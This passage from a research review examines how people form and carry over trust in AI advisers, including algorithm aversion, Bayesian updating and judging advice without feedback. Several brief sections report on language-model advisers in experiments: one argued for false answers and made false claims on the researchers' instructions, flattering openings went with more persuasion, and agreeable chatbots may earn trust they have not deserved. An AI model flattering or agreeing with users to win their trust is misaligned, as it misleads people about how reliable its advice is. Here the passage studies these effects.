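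Qin and colleagues also tested an idea closer to Castelo and colleagues'. Thirteen coders rated 93 situations from 1 to 6 on how much logical reasoning and how much emotion they involved. People did not significantly prefer AI in any group of tasks defined by either new rating, whether it was paired with one of the original two or with the other new one. Where AI seemed less capable, d was −0.50 for the more emotional tasks and −0.53 for the less emotional ones. Where it seemed more capable, d was 0.18 and 0.07, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. Emotion made only one difference, which was borderline (p = 0.0499). Among tasks that called for a lot of reasoning, people were more averse to AI on the emotional ones (d = −0.40) than on the others (d = −0.17).

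These results count against the idea that people divide tasks into thinking and feeling and leave only the thinking to machines. They count less against Castelo and colleagues' explanation that people doubt algorithms on subjective tasks because they expect algorithms to do those tasks badly. If they are right, subjectivity affects reliance through perceived capability, so an analysis that already includes capability will find little additional effect of subjectivity.

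Judging that AI is better than people at a task is close in meaning to preferring AI for it, so a strong link between the capability ratings and preference partly reflects that overlap. The ratings also came from coders rather than the original participants, some of whom took part more than twenty years ago, when computers could do much less.

When AI seemed less capable, people were at least as averse to it on impersonal tasks as on personal ones. The need for personal treatment therefore doesn't always add to their aversion. Thinking that the AI is bad at a task is apparently enough to make people avoid it.

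### Doubting the AI or disliking it

All of these explanations leave open whether people hold back because they think the AI performs worse or because they would prefer a human even if it performed equally well. Antoniou puts both reasons into one model of a person who judges an answer after learning whether a human or an algorithm gave it. Her extra favour towards the human is

aversion = [τq / (τq + τη)] × (μH − μA) + (cA − cH)

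Here μH and μA are how good she expects human and algorithmic answers to be, and cH and cA are how much she dislikes taking an answer from each. The fraction is the weight she gives to her expectations, which depends on how precise they are (τq) and how precisely the answer reveals its quality (τη).

Suppose a human critic and a chatbot write equally good comments on a poem. A reader expects the human's comments to deserve 8 out of 10 and the chatbot's 6, and she takes another point off the chatbot's because she dislikes machine criticism. If she can't tell good comments from bad, she relies entirely on her expectations, and the human's advantage is 2 + 1 = 3 points. If she learns as much from reading the comments as from her expectations, she gives her expectations half the weight, and the advantage falls to 1 + 1 = 2 points. If she can see exactly how good each comment is, only the 1 point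 of dislike remains.

In the model, aversion might be greatest on subjective tasks, even among people who have no special feelings about such tasks, because quality is harder to see there and people fall back on their general opinion of machines. Outcome feedback can correct those opinions (μH and μA), but not a dislike (cH or cA).

Antoniou tested the model in March 2025 with 349 people in Britain. Each judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct, and earned £0.50 for every accurate judgement. Some participants had objective questions, such as an applicant's chance of winning a scholarship that goes to 5% of applicants. Others had subjective ones, such as whether a rent freeze would ease a city's housing crisis. Antoniou told them that the answers came from academic economists or from AI chatbots, or didn't name a source. The answers were the same in every case.

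She found no sign of aversion. On a scale from −5 (rejecting all five answers) to 5 (accepting all five), participants given subjective questions scored the economists' answers 0.26 higher than the chatbots', while those given objective questions scored the economists' answers 0.12 lower. Neither gap was statistically significant, nor was the difference between them.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Antoniou calculated that it had about a 52% chance of detecting one, and the data are compatible with the gap being well over a point wider on subjective questions. The two sets of questions may also not have differed in the way the model requires. Participants accurately judged an average of 1.18 more answers in the subjective set, which suggests that quality was, if anything, easier to judge there.

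Even for the subjective questions, Antoniou used a 70% consensus among academic economists to define a correct answer. Participants who wanted the money had to guess what experts would accept, and acting on a dislike of chatbots would only have reduced their earnings. Nobody could pay readers in the same way for judging a poem correctly. Judging an answer already on the screen also differs from deciding whom to ask, and Antoniou suggests that aversion may matter more when people hand over a decision.

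Stated attitudes still vary by field. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) asked 280 Italians to imagine using an AI for insurance, medicine and personal relationships. Trust was highest for insurance and lowest for relationships. Overall, participants trusted systems that generate content less than systems that make recommendations, clearly so for relationships but not for medicine. The researchers had expected the opposite, given the excitement about generative AI.

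Participants in this study used no AI and saw no results, so their ratings describe the attitudes they would bring to a first encounter. The three fields also differ in how intimate they are and how serious a mistake would be. Castelo and colleagues found that people rely less on algorithms when the stakes are higher, whatever the type of task, so the ranking can't be attributed to subjectivity alone.

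Language models may be poor substitutes for people in surveys about trust in algorithms. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that, when asked directly, five of eight models gave humans significantly higher trust scores than algorithms on every task; people's answers are much more mixed.

The preference for humans over AI has also weakened over time. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average d was −0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those from 2020 onwards. In the later group, people judged AI's competence and performance to be about the same as humans' (0.02), while their feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) still slightly favoured humans. In terms of Antoniou's model, the gap in expectations seems to have closed, leaving a mild dislike, though the later studies also used different systems and tasks. If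 that reading is right, further evidence that AI performs well will do little to reduce the remaining reluctance, because most people who feel it no longer doubt the AI's competence.

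## The case that trust carries over from one task to another

The third view is that people generally start a new task with the opinion they already have of the AI. If the woman with the poem has never seen her chatbot judge poems well or badly, she has to base her opinion of its judgment on something else, and the chess is an obvious source. A mistaken starting opinion need not do much harm when results are quick and undisputed, because the user soon gets evidence from the new task, but when results come late or never, the user may have nothing else to go on.

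### One assistant, three tasks

The most direct test is an experiment by Biswas and colleagues in which participants used what looked like one AI assistant for grammar questions, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers had written the assistant's answers in advance so that it was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the image questions. The experiment had 7,200 trials in total, and each participant did all three tasks in a random order. Participants rated the assistant's likely accuracy before each task and learned after every trial whether it had been right.

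Participants did not start each task afresh, although the researchers reasoned that a rational person would, because the tasks were unrelated. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3.0 points higher in the next, or 4.3 points in a simpler version of the analysis.

Some of this link probably reflects people's general trust in AI rather than carry-over. A person who rates any AI highly will give the assistant a high rating after the grammar task and another before the travel task, even if the first rating has no effect on the second. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with a starting belief 8.4 points higher. When the researchers compared each participant's ratings only with that same participant's other ratings, the link shrank to 0.4 points for every 10 and was no longer statistically significant.

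That check is probably too strict. It uses only two observations per person and tends to hide real carry-over. A participant who happens to start her second task with an unusually high trust rating will tend to finish it with a high one too. When she then starts the third task with a more typical rating, she appears to have lost trust after a good experience.

The random order of the tasks provides cleaner evidence, because chance decided whether a participant had just seen the assistant do well or badly. For every 10 points of actual accuracy in the previous task, participants' starting belief in the next task was about 0.9 points higher. Someone who came from the image questions would start about 5 points higher than someone who came from grammar. This may understate the effect, since participants who had the same third task had all done the same two tasks before it, only in a different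 order. But the assistant always did best on images and worst on grammar, so the comparison can't separate its record from other differences between the tasks. For example, participants may have been more impressed that a machine could interpret a picture.

Participants' beliefs about the assistant's accuracy also predicted how much they relied on it. Suppose one participant finishes a task thinking the assistant is right 90% of the time, and another thinks it is right 50% of the time. On the researchers' two main estimates, their beliefs would be 12 to 17 points apart at the start of the next task. If the second participant would let the assistant answer half the time, the first would do so about 55% to 58% of the time, other things being equal, which is a modest difference given how much their experiences differed. Participants who were confident in their own ability also relied on the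 assistant less at any given level of belief, so a poet who is confident in her own writing may ignore a chatbot she thinks is good.

### How new results correct an old impression

Within each task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. For an AI whose answers are either right or wrong, the calculation is simple. A starting belief of Beta(a, b) describes a person who reasons as if she had already seen a right answers and b wrong ones, and

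estimated accuracy = a / (a + b)

Each new right answer adds 1 to a, and each wrong one adds 1 to b.

Suppose the woman's experience with chess leads her to start a new task at Beta(8, 2), so that she expects the chatbot to be right 80% of the time. If its first answer is wrong, her estimate should fall to 8/11, or 0.73. After ten answers, five right and five wrong, she should be at Beta(13, 7), with an estimate of 13/20, or 0.65. Her estimate is still above 0.50 because her starting belief counts for as much as the ten answers. She would need to see 50 answers, half of them wrong, before her estimate fell to 0.55.

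If she updates at half the Bayesian rate, her estimate falls by 0.075 instead of 0.15, to about 0.73. If she never learns which answers were right, it stays at 0.80 no matter how many answers she reads.

The same arithmetic shows how long carry-over lasts. Suppose a second user had a worse experience at chess and starts the new task at 0.65, holding that belief just as firmly, so the two users begin 15 points apart. After the same ten results, the gap should shrink to 7.5 points, but if they update at half the Bayesian rate, it will be about 11. Without results, the gap stays at 15 points and still comes entirely from chess.

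The "half" in this finding depends on an unusual measurement. To apply Bayes' rule, Biswas and colleagues needed to know how firmly each participant held her starting belief, which is the sum a + b. They inferred this by asking what she would believe if the assistant's next answer turned out to be right, and what she would believe if it was wrong. Participants then moved about half as far as these hypothetical answers implied. They may have learned too slowly or exaggerated how much a single result would sway them. Many of the hypothetical answers also failed basic consistency checks. In the strictest analysis, which kept 3,430 updates, participants updated at 52% of the Bayesian rate, while looser analyses gave 47% to 49%.

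### Which tasks people treat as related

People who see an AI answer one question revise their expectations about only some other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from mathematics and law to literature. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most answers did not change anyone's estimate for the other question. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to pick pairs that would change people's beliefs, and eventually collected 18,972 judgements.

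The trained model predicts that a wrong answer about chemistry will probably make people doubt the AI on metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom will not affect what they expect of its arithmetic. It also predicts that wrong answers change people's expectations more often than right ones. For random pairs of questions, the chance that a person would change her estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

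These results seem to conflict with the carry-over between grammar, travel and images, but a single answer is very little evidence. In the example above, one wrong answer lowers the woman's estimate for that task by 7 points. If 30% to 40% of that drop carried over to an unrelated task, her estimate there would fall by only 2 or 3 points, which many people would round to zero. Participants in the three-task experiment, by contrast, had seen ten answers before they moved to the next task.

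People also expect an AI's abilities to be more closely correlated than a person's. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants guessed their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. The researchers chose AIs that were about as accurate on each topic as their human counterparts. Participants who never saw scores expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, but expected the other person to beat them by only 0.8.

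Two thirds of the participants saw the true scores after each set of questions, so their feedback was quick and objective. They still expected an AI's scores on different topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the real patterns were similar. After 16 sets, their estimates of how the weaker AIs would score on each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average. Someone who makes this mistake will rely too much on an AI for its worst topics and too little for its best ones.

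Vafa and colleagues show how this kind of generalization can make a better AI less useful. An AI might be able to do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fail at single-variable calculus. A user who sees it succeed at the first two will naturally assume that it can do the third, and will give it single-variable problems that it gets wrong. She might make fewer mistakes with a weaker AI that could do only arithmetic, because she would soon notice its limits.

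Their data include similar failures by Llama-2, a language model from 2023. It correctly answered a question about Hume's account of morality, which led people to expect more of it on another moral question. It then failed that question, which asked whether a stabbing or confiscating a child's games was clearly wrong. The researchers also simulated users who relied on a model only when they were at least 99% sure of it. GPT-4 came last of eight models, although it came first when the simulated users needed to be only 50% sure. The differences at the 99% threshold were tiny and all eight models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the reason for it, which is that a generally capable AI gives people grounds to trust it even on tasks it does badly.

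### Easy mistakes and hard successes

When a person fails at an easy task, we reasonably doubt that she can do a harder one of the same kind. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people reason the same way about AI, which they call human projection. They tested this with 414 school mathematics problems, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, but it did no better on problems people found easy than on those they found hard.

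Participants nevertheless expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that were hard for humans. As problems got harder, their predictions for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as their predictions for another person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

In a further experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Each problem was either blue or green. The AI solved 66% of the problems of each colour, while people solved 78% of the blue ones and 23% of the green ones. The best policy was therefore to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI. At the end, participants decided who would handle ten more problems of each colour. When the AI had a name and a humanlike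 manner, 34% of participants gave it all 20 problems and 55% chose the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% gave it all 20 and 73% chose the best policy.

A third of the first group generalized from the AI's success on hard problems to easy ones, even after 60 quick and indisputable results. The mistake did fairly little harm. Using the AI for everything would yield about 13.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 under the best policy and 10.1 without the AI. The groups were also small, at 59 and 58 people.

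Dreyfuss and Raux then studied something closer to everyday advice, a chatbot for parents called Dewey that sometimes misunderstood a question and answered a different one. They showed 905 current or expectant parents some of these failures. All the answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make and others were not. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, but a recommendation of baby food is bizarre.

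Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lost 75% more trust in Dewey. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable mistakes. Later use was also lower, at 1.3% compared with 3.3%, but those figures represent only about 6 and 15 people. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the parents who stayed away probably missed good advice because of errors that were a poor guide to the chatbot's general quality.

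Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report a similar pattern in four experiments. Participants were less likely to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make a "blatant" mistake, one that even people with limited expertise can confidently recognise.

These findings suggest that an AI's general reputation will depend heavily on tasks where mistakes are easy to see. If a chatbot miscounts the lines in a poem, the poet may then dismiss its comments on the imagery. But if its comments on the imagery are poor, she may never notice, so they won't make her doubt its counting. Trust can therefore carry over from checkable tasks to contested ones much more easily than the reverse.

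### Distrust that spreads to other systems

Trust can also carry over from one AI to another. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) examined how people respond when they learn that an AI has failed in government work, such as deciding who should receive disability benefits. Across 13 studies with 3,724 participants, learning of one algorithm's failure led people to expect failure from a different algorithm more than learning of one official's failure led them to expect it from another official.

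Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing AI systems as much alike, the way they often see members of groups they don't belong to. Separately, 300 people rated how much various algorithms and officials belonged to the same group as they did. On a scale from 1 to 7, the algorithms averaged 1.86 and the officials 5.34. The researchers doubt that government systems are actually so alike, because agencies build their own or buy them from different suppliers. Similarity is more plausible among consumer products, many of which run on the same few companies' models. If two apps use the same model, a failure in one is a good reason to be wary of the other.

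Their studies varied the system but largely kept to the same kind of administrative work. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) used several tasks to test whether seeing one algorithm perform badly puts people off unrelated algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues, it did, partly by changing how effective people thought humans and AI were together. A user who generalizes this way may avoid a good diagnostic system because a chatbot once gave her a bad recipe.

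Neither line of work shows that good experiences spread between systems as much as bad ones do. These studies give a hospital reason to worry that a scandal over someone else's AI could reduce patients' trust in the hospital's own software, but no basis for assuming that patients who are happy with a chess program will trust that software.

### When carry-over is reasonable

Carrying trust over is a mistake only if success at one task is a poor guide to success at the next. Suppose a user doesn't know whether she has a strong AI or a weak one, and that across the AIs she might have, skill at task A has a correlation of r with skill at task B. If skills vary by the same amount on both tasks, her best simple estimate is

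expected skill at B = average skill at B + r × (skill at A − average skill at A)

If the correlation between AIs' scores in grammar and travel planning is 0.4, a user whose AI scores 20 points above average at grammar should expect it to score 8 points above average at travel planning. For tasks with a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4, it would then be about right for 3 or 4 points of trust to carry over for every 10.

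In the three-task experiment, any carry-over counts as a departure from rationality, which amounts to setting r at zero. The researchers could reasonably do this because they had fixed the accuracies themselves, but participants had no way of knowing that r was zero. Outside the laboratory, one system's skills may well be correlated, because the same model handles many tasks and improving it may improve several of them together. So someone who finds that an unfamiliar chatbot writes muddled emails has some reason to be wary of its travel plans.

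The case for carry-over is weaker when the user already knows that her chatbot is one of the best. Good results at chess then mostly confirm that it is a strong system, and they are little evidence of whether poetry is one of its strengths or weaknesses. If the chatbot passes her moves to a separate chess program, its wins are almost no evidence of its own abilities.

The human evidence has limited value here because it does not establish how far skill at one kind of task predicts skill at another across today's systems. Kelly and colleagues found similar correlations between topics for their AIs and their people, but they had chosen the AIs to match the people. The mathematics results show that different problems were hard for ChatGPT 3.5 and for humans, but they concern differences between questions within one subject.

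Researchers can in principle estimate r for medicine, because they can score diagnoses against a reference standard, even if it is imperfect or takes years to arrive. To estimate it for poetry, they must first decide whose verdict counts as correct. A critic who values originality and one who values craft might score the same chatbot's comments differently, and so get different correlations with chess. They could then disagree about whether the woman was right to let the chess influence her, even if they agreed on everything she and the chatbot had done.

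### From scoreable tasks to contested ones

None of these experiments had people use an AI for a game and then take its advice on medicine, art or writing. All three tasks in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues could be scored. Travel planning, one of the three, is usually largely a matter of taste, but the researchers gave each travel problem exactly one correct itinerary. Vafa and colleagues likewise used only questions with a single correct answer, even for literature and morality. The parenting study comes closer to advice that people argue about, but the answers its participants saw addressed the wrong question, so any parent could recognise them as useless.

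The carry-over of 3 or 4 points for every 10 may therefore be too high or too low for a contested task. It may be too high because people who see a task as subjective may hold back from using AI, however well it has done on other tasks. But any trust that carries over should last longer, since users will get no results to correct it. A small initial effect could influence a user for years, while a larger one on a scoreable task would fade within a few dozen answers.

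An experiment could measure the initial effect by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that wins or loses at a game, then recording how much weight they give its advice on a poem, for which there is no correct verdict. If both groups gave the advice the same weight, the game would have had no effect on their reliance. If the group with the winning chatbot gave it more weight, trust would have carried over to a contested task. The experimenters would still have to judge separately whether the advice deserved the extra weight.

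## Whether people can judge an AI without seeing results

Users who never see results can still learn something about an AI from its advice. The woman with the poem would think less of her chatbot if it misquoted one of her lines. If such clues let people judge an AI well, missing results matter much less than the first view implies, and people will soon replace any trust carried over from chess with a better-informed opinion. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same kind of advice, telling only some people how it turned out, and seeing who takes the adviser's next suggestion.

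### Five conversations with an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on this question. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if it were shrunk to the same size. They also rated their confidence in each answer. They got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing.

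Participants then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", a language model, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant changed it.

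In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, 128 students went through the same procedure without learning any of the answers. In both, the last conversation was about a question the student felt very unsure of. Experiment 3 was a harder test. Chance decided which of its 420 students would learn the answers, and the last conversation was about the question on which each student was most confidently right, with an average confidence of 95%. These are the shares of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in the last conversation:

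| Experiment | Participants learned the answers | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had been right half the time | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 3, the adviser with the bad record persuaded slightly more people than the one with the good record, but with roughly 50 people in each group, this could easily be chance (p = 0.35). With feedback, the adviser with the good record persuaded a share of people 46 percentage points higher. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so the two sets of students may have differed in some other way, but the random assignment in Experiment 3 largely removes that doubt.

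About half the students in Experiment 3 had no conversations and instead saw a one-line message from an "LLM Assistant" that named an answer without giving reasons. The messages persuaded far fewer people than the conversations did (17% against 42%), but the effect of the source's record of right and wrong answers was similar. With feedback, 25% of students followed a source that had always been right and 6% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. So people can learn from an adviser's record without having any rapport with it.

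Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models "starts high and is lost rather than gained". This fits Experiment 2, in which about nine in ten students accepted the advice without evidence that the adviser was any good. It fits Experiment 3 less well, because the always-right adviser persuaded 38% of students who saw no results and 67% of those who did. Seeing it succeed apparently raised students' trust considerably. In the earlier experiments, trust may have seemed unable to rise mainly because it was already close to its maximum.

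### Learning how often an adviser is right

In Experiment 3, the adviser's final answer was always false. Two thirds of the students who had watched it succeed four times gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, because seeing the adviser's good record had made them easier to mislead.

Even so, they had good reason to switch. Across the four experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and the students who got feedback had just seen two of their own confident answers turn out to be mistakes. Suppose one of them starts with no opinion about the adviser, or Beta(1, 1). After four right answers, Bayes' rule puts its accuracy at 5/6. If her own confident answers are right 55% of the time, and her errors are unrelated to the adviser's, then when the two disagree

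chance that the adviser is right = (5/6 × 0.45) / (5/6 × 0.45 + 1/6 × 0.55) ≈ 0.80

If the adviser had been wrong four times, the same calculation would give about 0.14. Based on these figures, she should switch in the first case and keep her own answer in the second, which is what most students did. Their reliance was appropriate given what they could have known, although everyone who switched ended up with a wrong answer.

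From four results, the students could learn roughly how often the adviser was right, but almost nothing about when. In Experiment 1, the final advice was true for about half the students. The adviser persuaded 76% of students when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that could be due to chance. Students' accuracy on the final question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. This is unsurprising, because the questions covered unrelated topics and the adviser sounded much the same whether it was right or wrong. A chess player who reviews hundreds of positions has a far better chance of learning where her engine makes mistakes.

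Students had less reason to follow an adviser with a bad record, because when a question has two options and the adviser has been wrong every time, the sensible response is to choose the other option. Yet 61% of the students in Experiment 1 switched to such an adviser's answer. The students were so unsure of the question that Jones and colleagues estimate about 40% would have switched by chance, but 61% is reliably higher. The same group rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so their trust had fallen further than their reliance.

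### Doubting the answer without doubting the adviser

Many of the students who got no feedback evidently noticed that something was wrong with the false arguments. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with these students, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But in the last conversation, those who had heard four false arguments were as easy to persuade as those who had heard four true ones.

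Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The ratings from Experiment 2 fit this explanation. Without seeing any results, students estimated that the always-right adviser was wrong less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but then followed both about equally often.

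How well people resisted false arguments depended on what they already believed. The researchers pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not affect the comparison. They estimated that the truth was only about 1 percentage point more persuasive than a falsehood when participants had been 50% confident in their own answer, and about 17 points more persuasive when they had been 90% confident. People mostly ask an AI about things they are unsure of, when they have little to test its arguments against. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, though those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were a little harder. The model persuaded people more often when its opening message flattered them, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they cannot say that it caused people to agree.

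The experiments may exaggerate how easily people defer to AI in ordinary life. The participants earned nothing for being right, so they had little reason to argue. The model also deliberately argued for the wrong answer, though it could have answered most of the questions correctly. An ordinary chatbot makes most of its mistakes by accident, and these may be easier to spot. But no ordinary chatbot is wrong every time. If people who got no feedback could not detect an adviser that always gave the wrong answer, they would have had even less chance of detecting one that was wrong a fifth of the time.

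### Agreement as a substitute for results

Earlier experiments found that people can judge advisers without feedback, and Jones and colleagues had expected to find the same. In Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and said which box had more. They then heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers, each with her own face and recorded voice, and gave a final answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

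The participants without feedback still moved further towards the accurate advisers. They also moved further towards advisers who were always right when they said they were sure, although all four advisers sounded sure equally often. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between people with and without feedback, but with only 23 people in each group, they could easily have missed one.

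They propose that people use agreement as a substitute for results. If two people answer a question with two options, they agree when both are right and when both are wrong. If the participant is right with probability a and the adviser with probability b, and their errors are unrelated,

agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Pescetelli and Yeung adjusted the task's difficulty so that each participant was right about 70% of the time. At that accuracy, an adviser who is right 80% of the time agrees with the participant on 62% of trials, and one who is right 60% of the time agrees on 54%. Because the better adviser agrees more often, a participant who hears enough advice can tell the two apart without learning any of the answers. Participants in this experiment heard each adviser 100 times.

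The equation also shows that the method fails when the participant is right half the time, because a is then 0.5 and the agreement rate is 50% however good or bad the adviser is. This was nearly the case in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where participants were right on about half the questions. Users who need advice more can learn less about an adviser from whether it agrees with them.

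A person who can't see results can judge an adviser better by giving the most weight to agreement on answers she is sure of, because people are usually right more often when they are confident. If she is 80% sure and the adviser disagrees, she can put his chance of being right at about 20% and lower her opinion of him accordingly. If she is only guessing, his disagreement should hardly count against him. Pescetelli and Yeung call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic.

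Jones and colleagues deliberately made it useless to judge an adviser by whether it agreed with a participant's confident answers. They chose four questions on which the participant was highly confident, two of which she had answered correctly and two incorrectly. The always-right adviser supported her two correct answers and challenged her two mistakes, while the always-wrong adviser did the opposite. Both therefore agreed with her twice and disagreed twice, so without feedback she could not tell them apart this way. For these questions, the method would not have worked much better even without this selection. If confident answers are right 55% of the time, the always-right adviser will agree with 55% of them and the always-wrong adviser with 45%.

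The result is therefore most relevant to users who can't use their own knowledge to judge the AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about her own profession is right about most of what she feels sure of, so she could learn a fair amount about its accuracy from how often it contradicts her.

### Advisers who share the user's mistakes

Agreement can also mislead a knowledgeable user if the adviser tends to make the same mistakes. In a second experiment with 46 new participants, Pescetelli and Yeung varied the advisers' accuracy and their rate of agreement separately. One adviser agreed with about 79% of a participant's correct answers and 83% of her incorrect ones. Because this adviser agreed more often when she was wrong, its agreement should have made her slightly less confident.

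Participants who got no feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who often agreed with them, but not to advisers who were accurate. In their final answers, they moved further towards advisers who often agreed with them and also somewhat further towards accurate ones, though the evidence for the effect of accuracy is borderline (p = 0.05). When two advisers were equally accurate, even participants who got feedback put more trust in the one who agreed with them more often.

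These advisers were recordings of people, but there is similar evidence about AI. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) cites Lu and Yin's (2021) finding that people who get little feedback on a model's performance judge its reliability by how often it agrees with them. A chatbot that tends to agree with users could therefore earn their trust for the wrong reason. Jones and colleagues list agreeableness among the features of AI assistants that might have this effect.

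### Implausible answers

Users can also notice when an adviser says something absurd. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) in which people guessed the dates of historical events and received advice consisting of a best guess and a range of years. Participants could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, and the experimenters suggested three possible ways they did so. Suppose the event is the signing of the United States Constitution in 1787. An adviser who gives a range of 1100 to 2020 clearly has little idea of the date. A guess of 1450 is far enough off for almost anyone to notice. A guess of 1778 is close, and may prompt a vague memory that makes the answer seem right.

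A choice between two options gives people few such clues, because an adviser who picks the wrong one is not wrong by any visible amount. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, the adviser could also explain why its answer only seemed odd. A strange claim with a fluent explanation is harder to reject than a bare number, since many physics questions have surprising answers and the user can't be sure whether she has caught a mistake or learned something.

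### Feedback that raises reliance more than accuracy

Showing people results does not always help them much. Ahn and colleagues asked 800 people in one experiment and 711 in another to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants saw each person's age and race, how the two had rated each other, and how similar their interests were. They gave a probability from 0% to 100%, and later saw an AI's prediction and revised their own. After each revision, some participants learned what the couple had decided. The AI predicted better than people did, so relying on it more should have improved their predictions.

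Feedback increased the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It reduced the error in people's predictions by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.05 in the second, though the second reduction could easily be due to chance. Adding an explanation of how the AI reached its predictions had no robust effect on reliance and no detectable effect on accuracy.

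Feedback brought people closer to the AI's figure, but it also made them more likely to overshoot it or move away from it. Overshooting (a weight of advice above 1) rose from 8.5% of decisions without feedback to 21.3% with it, and moving away (a weight below 0) rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. Moderate overshooting did little harm, but people who moved more than twice as far as the AI suggested lost some of the benefit of its advice.

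In the study, participants often went against the AI soon after taking advice that turned out to be less accurate than their own first prediction. This is an easy mistake to make when feedback is quick and objective but depends heavily on chance. If the AI gives a couple a 60% chance of agreeing to a second date and they decide against it, the forecast may still have been good, since 40% of such couples should decide against it. Participants saw only ten results that counted towards their score, far too few to tell an unlucky forecast from a bad one. A wrong answer to a physics question is much clearer evidence against the adviser who gave it.

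### How people read a record of successes and failures

People draw different conclusions from the same record depending on what they think produced it. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people sequences of eight successes and failures and asked whether they would count on the next attempt to succeed. Different groups saw identical sequences but read that they came from an AI predicting share prices, a human forecaster doing the same, or rolls of dice. A high success rate raised people's expectations most for the supposed human, less for the AI, and least for the dice. After a streak, people tended to expect the opposite result next from the dice, much more than from the AI or the human.

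The last of the four experiments by Jones and colleagues seems to show the opposite. Participants were paired with either GPT-5, an OpenAI model, or another person, and both kinds of adviser had to argue for whichever answer the researchers chose. Every participant learned the correct answers. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants when it had always been right and 55% when it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

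The most likely explanation is that participants in the second case could hear the advisers' reasons. Many human advisers knew little about the questions. Even when defending the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A participant who learns that such an adviser was right may think it was luck. Participants in Herold and colleagues' study saw only successes and failures, so they had to rely on their general ideas about people and machines.

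Herold and colleagues also gave participants good or bad feedback on their own decisions about when to rely on the next prediction, then let them choose an AI or a human for a final round. Good feedback, compared with bad, had much the same effect on that choice whether participants had been judging an AI or a human. Everyone in this part of the experiment got feedback, so it doesn't test whether seeing results matters, but it gives no sign that people punish an AI more than a human for a disappointing experience.

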